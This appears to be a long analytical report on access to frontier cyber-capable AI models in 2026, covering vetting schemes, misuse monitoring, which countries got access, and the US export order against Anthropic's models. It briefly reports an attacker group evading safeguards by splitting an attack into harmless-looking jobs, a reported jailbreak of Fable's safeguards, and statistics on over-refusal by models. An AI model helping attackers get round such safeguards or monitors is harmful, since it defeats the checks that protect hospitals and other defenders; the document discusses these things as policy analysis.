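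Monitoring is harder when customers don't want OpenAI to see their work. A security firm's chats, for example, may describe exactly how to break into its clients. OpenAI has therefore agreed to keep no record of some business customers' requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that the older safeguards judged each request separately. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 by splitting an attack into jobs that each looked harmless.

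OpenAI's Private Safety Processing searches for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps control of the data. If it detects possible misuse, OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity. GPT-6 Cyber customers with the no-records arrangement must set up this system.

The privacy makes false alarms harder to resolve, because staff who cannot read the requests can't see that the "attack" was an authorised test. The customer has to investigate and decide whether to show OpenAI the evidence, which may contain a client's secrets. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI has given few details about how it will handle such mistakes.

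In late October OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some objected, fearing that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that users could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

### A billion dollars of access

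On 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help poorly funded defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Many of these are the critical but understaffed organisations that would be among the first to get access under the 2025 proposal.

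By then OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, roughly ten times the membership of Glasswing, although one organisation may have several workspaces. If OpenAI divided the credits equally among 2,000 recipients, each would get $500,000 worth, a hundred times the roughly $5,000 that Justicz spent to find several exploitable flaws. A town's water company with one computer technician could not repair the flaws it might find with that much, and OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months.

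Training may therefore be worth more to such places than credits. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American public bodies with cybersecurity, to teach staff how to check findings and organise repairs. However, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that filling in the form guarantees neither money nor access to a model. The subsidy is still useful to a water company, but it also introduces thousands of potential customers to OpenAI's products, so the headline figure is hard to treat as a donation.

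### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable is for ordinary customers, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is for approved organisations. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, a weaker Claude model answers it instead.

Passing flagged requests to the weaker model instead of refusing them makes the safeguards' mistakes less harmful to honest users. Suppose the programmer who maintains the hospital's scan program asks Fable what happens when a file name is too long, and the safeguards wrongly flag the question as an attack. A refusal would not help her, but the weaker model may well find the missing check. Attackers also get the weaker model's help, and people have already used ordinary Claude models to break into companies.

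The arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards, because any request that gets past them reaches a model as skilled as Mythos. A thief who copied Fable's weights would also get a model with that skill.

Organisations that need fewer restrictions apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. As with Daybreak, the company sets the conditions itself.

Anthropic says that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent with Fable 5.2. Axios reports that many defenders have complained of high refusal rates across the leading models, so they would welcome fewer blocks. But the figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or just more lenient. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 950 from honest users and 50 from attackers, and the new ones block 400. If those 400 include all 50 requests from attackers, the change has helped only honest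 users. But blocks would also have fallen by 60 percent if 30 of the attackers' requests now got through.

### A contractor, a student and a front company

Imagine that three applicants want Daybreak access to examine the hospital's scan program.

The hospital's security contractor has eight employees and a signed agreement to test the network. OpenAI allows users to test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, so the contractor has a good case for Blue access. It uses GPT-6 Sol to find the missing length check. The program's maker already has dozens of dubious AI-written reports to deal with and wants to see a working exploit before it acts. Developing one falls under Red, which requires separate approval and stronger verification. If OpenAI turns the contractor down, the maker may leave the report unread and the flaw unfixed in every hospital that uses the program.

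The student is 20, has no employer and can apply only for Blue. He can buy a security key and prove his identity, but that doesn't establish his intentions, and he has no record of handling incidents and no client to vouch for him. He could be another Justicz, or he could be like the two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to collect possible zero-days in network equipment. If OpenAI rejects him, it loses one subscription, and the public may miss out on a patch without anyone ever knowing.

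A criminal could register a company, build a website offering security tests and hire someone with a clean passport to apply for verified access. A new company has no history, so it would pass any check limited to past misconduct. Audits and references from past clients would be harder to fake, but an honest firm in its first year couldn't supply them either.

Once approved, the criminal tells the model that the hospital has ordered a test. The model can't tell a forged letter from the contractor's real one. A phone call to the hospital would expose the lie, but OpenAI's guide for applicants doesn't mention one. Monitoring might reveal that the company copies thousands of patient records after proving it can get in, which a tester has no reason to do, but by then the criminal has the records.

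### The cost of each mistake

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are defenders. A fairly good check stops 90 percent of the criminals and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the defenders. It lets in 10 criminals and turns away 990 defenders, so about eleven of every twelve people it rejects are defenders.

Now suppose the company tightens the check until it stops 98 percent of the criminals but also rejects 30 percent of the honest applicants. The check now admits only 2 criminals but turns away 2,970 defenders. For each of the 8 additional criminals it stops, about 250 more defenders lose access. The tighter check is worthwhile only if one admitted criminal would do more harm than those 250 defenders would have prevented.

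A strict check probably isn't worthwhile for Blue, because its users get less than Red users do and many of the defenders it rejects would have fixed real flaws. It looks more worthwhile for GPT-6 Cyber, because a single ransomware gang could use that model against hundreds of hospitals. It is therefore sensible in principle to check users of the strongest model strictly and users of the model below it more lightly. This becomes less sensible as cheap open-weight models improve, since a rejected criminal can then download a substitute. A rejected defender can too, but many companies forbid their staff to run unapproved models on confidential code.

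Wrongly approving a customer hurts a developer's reputation more than wrongly rejecting one. The press will name the developer if an approved customer robs a hospital, but not if a contractor fails to prevent the robbery because it was denied access. This pushes the companies to refuse too many applicants, while the wish for paying customers pushes the other way. Neither pressure reliably leads to the balance that would be best for the public. To judge that balance, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company rejects, how many win on appeal and how many approved users it later bans. Neither company appears to have published these figures.

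Justicz told Fernholz that OpenAI seemed to have recently made Blue worse at finding flaws. Fernholz comments that limiting what potential criminals get may be a good thing, and mentions how easily Justicz had joined. But the limit also affects defenders whom OpenAI has already checked.

### Choosing who can compete

AI developers now decide which security companies can use the best tools, and they also sell security products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products that OpenAI offered in November. Daybreak Red Team uses AI agents to test web applications for flaws and check whether patches work, and Defense Factory prepares the patches. The hospital's contractor sells this kind of work, so when it applies for Red, it is asking a competitor for access to a better tool.

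Ordinary Daybreak approval covers internal security work and authorised tests, but it does not let a company build the models into something it sells or pass access on to its customers. To do either, the company must join a separate partner programme, which, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, lets approved firms use the models in their products and services. Partners include the consultancy Accenture, and by September they had announced more than 35 products and services. A start-up that OpenAI leaves out of the programme has to compete with those products using a weaker model.

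OpenAI has legitimate reasons for the restriction. If every customer could resell access, a criminal could avoid OpenAI's vetting by becoming a client of the least careful reseller. Glasswing had this problem with a contractor's account. The long list of partners suggests that OpenAI wants to supply the security industry more than it wants to shut it out, and companies it turns down can buy from Anthropic or Google.

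Still, a company could also use security as a convenient excuse to reject a rival, and the rejected firm would have trouble telling whether the concern was real. At present, a contractor that OpenAI rejects can appeal only to OpenAI. An outside body could hear appeals without seeing the model or taking over the vetting. It would need only the published criteria, the application and the company's reasons for the rejection.

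## Countries left outside and allies let in

A security firm that OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic or Google. But in April 2026 a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Delhi could not apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose its partners itself. The eleven partners it named were all American, and it did not name the other 40 or so, so outsiders can't tell how many were foreign. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Making of a Mythos*, which looks at the programme from India's point of view, called this an asymmetry in access. Britain was a partial exception, because its AI Security Institute was able to test the model.

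Governments, banks and hospitals around the world run much of the same software, so a flaw in it endangers all of them. Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026) reports that several European Union governments took their websites offline because of a flaw in the web language PHP.

Leaving a country out does less harm than it would seem from the list of partners, at least for popular products, because repairs can reach everyone who uses them. When Microsoft fixes Windows with the help of Mythos, a ministry in Delhi can install the same patch as an office in Seattle.

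The harm is greater for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system. If a Spanish company makes a hospital scan program and sells it only in Spain, no American partner has a reason to search it for flaws. A foreign firm's patch also can't fix flaws in how a ministry has set up its own network. Until a patch is ready, an excluded country also has to trust that the foreigners who know about a flaw in its systems will report it and not use it.

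### Finance ministries and banks

Within hours of the April announcement, the American treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives to warn them about the model. Several of the largest American banks began testing it at the officials' urging. The Bank of Canada summoned its country's major lenders the next day. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April, and participants in a meeting at Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed on 24 April to form a working group. Australia's banking regulator also met banks several times. Unlike the American banks, those in the other countries seem to have been warned without getting access to the model, which could have helped them act on the warning.

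According to Homeland Security News Wire, finance leaders and central bankers from countries including Germany, South Korea and India wanted access so they could repair their own financial systems. But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, praised Anthropic for limiting access. These positions are compatible, because a central banker may want very few institutions to have access and still want her own banks to be among them.

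In response to European banks' lack of access, the French AI developer Mistral began work on its own model.

### The request in Singapore

Anthropic excluded China deliberately. It had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security. At a closed meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and the company declined.

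The New York Times reported the exchange in May. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises that report, says the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue. In such a dialogue, people without an official role discuss what their governments may later negotiate. The news alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, and American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The Chinese embassy in the United States said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the Chinese government was involved.

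Outsiders can't settle which account is right. The American officials published no evidence for their judgement, and they had an interest in making the request look official. The embassy's denial proves little either, because a government can use unofficial talks to try out an idea that it can later disown. Which account is right probably made no difference to Anthropic's decision. Even if the think tank had asked on its own initiative, the company could not have made sure that the model stayed with people who only wanted to repair software.

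Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials see models like Mythos as potential weapons against their country. The officials also ask why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. This second complaint is partly justified. Chinese hospitals have patients to protect, and people in many other countries use Chinese routers and phones. If the excluded Chinese firms are leaving flaws unfound, as Mosk's comparison suggests they may be, their foreign customers are exposed too. However, a Chinese firm with Mythos could search American products for flaws as easily as its own, and Anthropic could not rely on a Chinese court to stop it.

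### Who was admitted

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. It consists of seven EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Switzerland, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. All of these countries are on good terms with the United States. None is in Africa or Latin America, though some of the unlisted countries might be.

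Anthropic's preference for very widely used software favours suppliers in large, rich countries. It would usually leave out a small country's only electricity company, even if that company's failure would be a national disaster. Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

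Also in June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that European politicians and security officials had been calling for access and for comparable European systems. On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The ban lasted until the end of the month.

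Even a favoured ally like the EU waited several months before ENISA got tools from both companies. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU obtained access to OpenAI's models in July after months of asking. On 10 September the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not yet have.

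OpenAI has also given its cyber models to the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine is under constant cyberattack, and its Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to look for flaws in civilian systems and develop fixes. In November, Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO had access too.

### What the allies found

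ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Clubic describes the worst, which was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program's password-reset links still worked after they had been used, so an attacker who obtained an old link could take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It was a logic error, so it adds to the evidence from Anthropic's tests, which dealt mostly with memory errors. All four flaws now have fixes.

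In November ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's own institutions, published a larger review of 27 software projects, using several frontier models, including OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's summary, the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them, or about 84. Outside firms, rather than maintainers, had confirmed a similar 94 percent of Anthropic's open-source findings. The summary does not give the severity of the 84 flaws or the number repaired. It also combines the results of all the models, so the 95 percent figure does not measure the performance of OpenAI's models alone.

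The Polish case is the best example of how one country's access can help others. CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the system that runs routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the search and tested each suspected flaw on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team checked that they stopped the attacks it had observed. Anyone with one of these routers can install the fixes, even in countries that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has admitted.

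OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. That would be enough for 3,000 attempts at a simulated company network under the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But an AI agent often sends the same text to the model again at every step, so it can use many tokens without getting much work done. OpenAI doesn't list any flaws that NATO, France, Germany or Ukraine found or fixed.

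Some of NATO's work went beyond searching code. In Crossed Swords, an exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, participants built AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them, while people oversaw the agents.

### Who can switch it off

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets frontier models. It accepts that companies may have good safety reasons to restrict access, but objects that applicants don't know the criteria or how the companies apply them. Giving the American government control of the decision would not answer this complaint, because European patients and bank customers do not vote in American elections.

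As a remedy, the Commission proposes to write a voluntary "blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access and how they should protect it. The Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August. If the developer of one of the most advanced models breaks the act's rules on serious risks, the Commission can demand access to evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But these powers don't entitle European organisations, such as hospitals, to use the model.

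The blueprint should also cover what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told Clubic in June that France's certification scheme for cloud services can reduce the risk that a foreign power shuts a service down. The scheme can't guarantee access to the technology itself if another government blocks its export. Strubel wanted national or European alternatives, but thought complete self-sufficiency made no sense.

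The Jakarta Post opinion piece *Digital sovereignty is in the fine print* (2026) describes a wartime precedent. After Russia damaged Ukraine's communications in 2022, the Ukrainian military came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk later refused a request to extend the service over Crimea.

The Starlink comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. When a country loses Starlink, the connection ends at once. If OpenAI cut off CERT Polska, the six router flaws would still have their fixes, and Poland would lose only future searches. But ENISA and CERT-EU have also used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions continuously, according to Clubic. Losing a model during an attack would be much more like losing Starlink. A government can limit this danger by using foreign models mainly for periodic searches and keeping a weaker substitute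 ready for daily monitoring.

The Jakarta Post raises a different objection to the EU's agreement with OpenAI. It argues that the agreement gives an American defence contractor a map of the weak points in Europe's hospitals, power grids and transport. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data they hold anywhere in the world.

This matters little for open-source programs like Vulnerability-Lookup, whose code OpenAI could search without permission, but much more for the layout of a hospital's network, at least until the hospital repairs the weaknesses. OpenAI's no-records arrangement would leave less for a court to demand, but in describing its work with governments, the company doesn't mention whether the European agencies have this arrangement.

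Europeans could avoid both problems by running a model on their own computers. But Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to hand over the weights, which a thief might copy, and could no longer monitor use or cut off an abuser. European organisations can already run open-weight models this way, and The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission has urged them to start using such models to find and fix flaws. These models are weaker than Mythos for now, though ENISA (2026) expected them to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months.

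### More holders and slow repairs

Each admitted country adds staff, contractors and passwords that a thief could exploit. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every holder has a 2 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. If one agency in each of the EU's 27 countries has access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 42 percent. If ENISA alone has access and passes its findings to the others, the chance is 2 percent.

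Central searching looks better for shared software, because one team can find a flaw in a router and everyone can install the patch. It works less well for a bank's private code or a ministry's network, because the owner would have to show its secrets to an agency in another country. A reasonable compromise is to let a few central teams search common software and to give national agencies access to the AI only for systems that nobody else may see. These agencies answer to governments that may want to spy, and a company in California will find it hard to tell whether a government is fixing the flaws it finds or using them to spy.

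None of this helps an organisation that doesn't install patches. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45 percent of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 percent carried out no security assessment in a full year. Because each of these companies serves many customers, one slow supplier can leave a region's clinics exposed. National policies scored much better, averaging 71.5 out of 100 on ENISA's index.

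Searching for more flaws can make such clinics less safe for a while, because attackers can learn from each published patch where the flaw was. If the allies find more flaws but patch no faster, the organisations with the fewest staff bear much of the extra risk.

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers now first exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch exists. That is a reason to search for flaws earlier, since even a hospital that patches immediately can be too late. But it doesn't make slow patching any less of a problem, because a few very early attacks can skew the average. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The average is seven days before the patch, yet a hospital that patched within four days would have stopped nine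 of the ten attacks.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments put too much attention and money into restricting models and too little into repair. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the American civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. A country that has to choose between a Mythos subscription and more technicians for its water companies should often choose the technicians.

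### Whether exclusion created rivals

Mistral's project is the clearest documented case of a company building a rival to Mythos because of the restriction. It shows that exclusion can lead a company to start such a project, but not that the resulting model will be as capable.

The EU's plans are partly a response to exclusion as well. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) reports that the EU has set aside €200 million for AI and cybersecurity under two existing programmes, and plans a competition for AI tools that repair flaws. The EU funded such work before Mythos, so Anthropic's choice of partners can't explain all of this. The temporary American ban may have had more influence than the original exclusion. The Commission published its plan 25 days after the ban began, and promised in it to prepare for access being withdrawn.

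The sum is small for the purpose. OpenAI alone has promised poorly funded defenders credits and training that it values at $1 billion. The Commission says that building Europe's own frontier models would need large, urgent investment. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, think the EU writes AI rules well but doubt it can build the technology fast enough.

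China is a weaker example than it may seem. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was aiming for a model close to Mythos in size. But Chinese developers were competing with American ones long before April 2026, and they would have wanted larger models even if Anthropic had admitted a think tank. Nobody has shown that the refusal in Singapore changed their plans.

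The claim that exclusion will push other countries towards Chinese AI is still a prediction. The Stimson Center argues that after the June ban, countries may avoid American models because Washington could withhold them. The closest documented case is ENISA's testing of Chinese open-weight models. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* reports that the agency's director confirmed the tests, which ENISA runs on networks cut off from the internet. The article presents them mainly as a way to find hidden dangers and inform regulation. ENISA was also testing the latest American models it could get, so the tests look more like caution than a change of supplier.

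In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues that countries should not try to copy existing AI technology. He says dozens of national projects would each spend billions rebuilding last year's technology for markets too small to support them, while American firms moved ahead. He represents a government whose companies would gain from that advice, but the cost problem is real, and it is worst for small countries.

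His argument is about profit and growth, but a country may want its own model as insurance. A model one generation behind can still find many flaws, as the ordinary Claude model in Claude Security did. It would not match an attacker who has the newest model, but a hospital could keep using it if a foreign government cut off access to all better models.

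## The US order of June 2026 and earlier export controls on software

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone, including Americans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it covered the models themselves and even their use over the internet.

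Governments had tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, and from 2013 about 40 countries tried to restrict exports of hacking tools. Both attempts ended in large concessions to the people who build and defend software.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

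A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

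In a formal letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would keep running.

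The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that they acted "reluctantly" after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal and Amodei thought their evidence was far too weak to justify one.

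On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and his criteria for ending the ban. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

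Meanwhile, Anthropic and the government held daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 organisations, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable remained unavailable.

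On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day for customers worldwide. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the others.

### What Anthropic promised in return

DW reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

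Anthropic said that, as its side of the bargain, it had trained a new filter against the reported bypass. It acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests from programmers more often. It offered government evaluators earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on attackers, and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre did say this about the old safeguards, its opinion undercuts the reason for the order, but only Anthropic has reported that opinion.

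The law firm Spencer Fane objects that the detailed terms are secret and that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the ban. The letter also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and gives Anthropic's customers no protection. The firm represented Legion in its lawsuit, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint is sound because outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept commitments they cannot read.

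One problem in June was that there was no agreed way to rate a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. A bypass that produces only what a freely available model can already produce would score low on the first criterion. Officials might reasonably want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

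### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that an export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

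The stated reason was the "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. According to News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also didn't fit its legal basis well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order also covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

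It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a Canadian programmer asks Fable about a bug, the model stays on computers Anthropic controls, and the programmer gets text. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

Export law applies most easily to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee in California counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including the people needed to repair the safeguards.

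The government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This theory would support a ban on giving foreigners some answers, but not obviously a ban on all answers, including help with a tax return, unless Anthropic's filters are too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

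The June order went furthest by treating any use of the model as an export. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets neither the source code nor the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

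The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a foreign developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the technology without seeing the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is probably not enough. Export law already distinguishes source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

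No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and Anthropic negotiated. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) had doubted that the order would survive a challenge from Anthropic, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reasons not to sue.

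The threat is therefore still effective. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that his staff had not sent the letter to other departments for review and did not have to. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026).

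OpenAI had already limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the government had approved. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

### Checking nationality online

An exporter of machine tools knows where its goods are going, but a company that runs an AI model online usually knows only a user's email address, payment card and apparent location. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that registration forms do not ask for nationality and that a cheap virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, can hide a user's location.

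The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so location would not have been enough anyway. A German engineer in San Francisco might share an office internet connection with an American colleague. Permanent residents do not count as foreign under the regulations, so Anthropic would have had to know the engineer's immigration status as well as her nationality. The driver's licence that got Max Justicz into OpenAI's Daybreak programme would not have established either, since many foreigners hold American licences.

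Business customers make the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build models into their internal tools, automated agents and products. An American maker of hospital software, for example, might have Fable check every change to its code. Anthropic would see only requests from the company's account, even if a programmer in Bangalore wrote some of the changes and read Fable's comments on them. To obey the order, the company would have to trace every path by which an answer might reach a foreigner.

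Even a good identity check would make many mistakes at this scale. If a service had 200 million users, half of them foreign, and its check were right 99 percent of the time, it would admit a million foreigners and shut out a million people entitled to use it. Each wrongful admission could be an offence. Anthropic had no reliable check on the evening of 12 June, and the order gave it no time to build one.

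Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The rule barred a Canadian bank's security team but not an American ransomware gang. An American could also pass Fable's answers to a friend abroad, and the R Street Institute saw nothing in the order to stop this.

### Who lost access

All of Fable's customers lost access to it, whatever their nationality. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model. It had been on the market for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Customers could also go back to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using until that week.

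The partners with Mythos 5 had more to lose, because Anthropic had given it to them specifically to find and repair flaws. Approved American defenders lost access for two weeks and foreign defenders for longer, while attackers who used other models continued as before. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs this delayed. The number may be small, because maintainers already had a backlog of thousands of unfixed flaws.

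Anthropic also could no longer use its best models for its own work. Many of its employees are foreign-born, and Axios reports that they were affected immediately. The partial restoration on 26 June let foreign employees of approved American companies use Mythos 5 again, but it did not extend to, for example, the security chief of a hospital in Madrid.

### An emergency measure or a reprisal

The case for the order starts with how little time officials had. They could not know on Friday how far the reported bypass went. If it gave access to most of Mythos's capabilities, a foreign intelligence service could have collected zero-days over the weekend, and switching the model off on Monday would not have recovered them. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argues that a fast, sweeping suspension was the conservative choice because it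 stopped the exports first and left the technical dispute for later.

Officials also say they tried persuasion first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company, so the suspicion adds little to the case.

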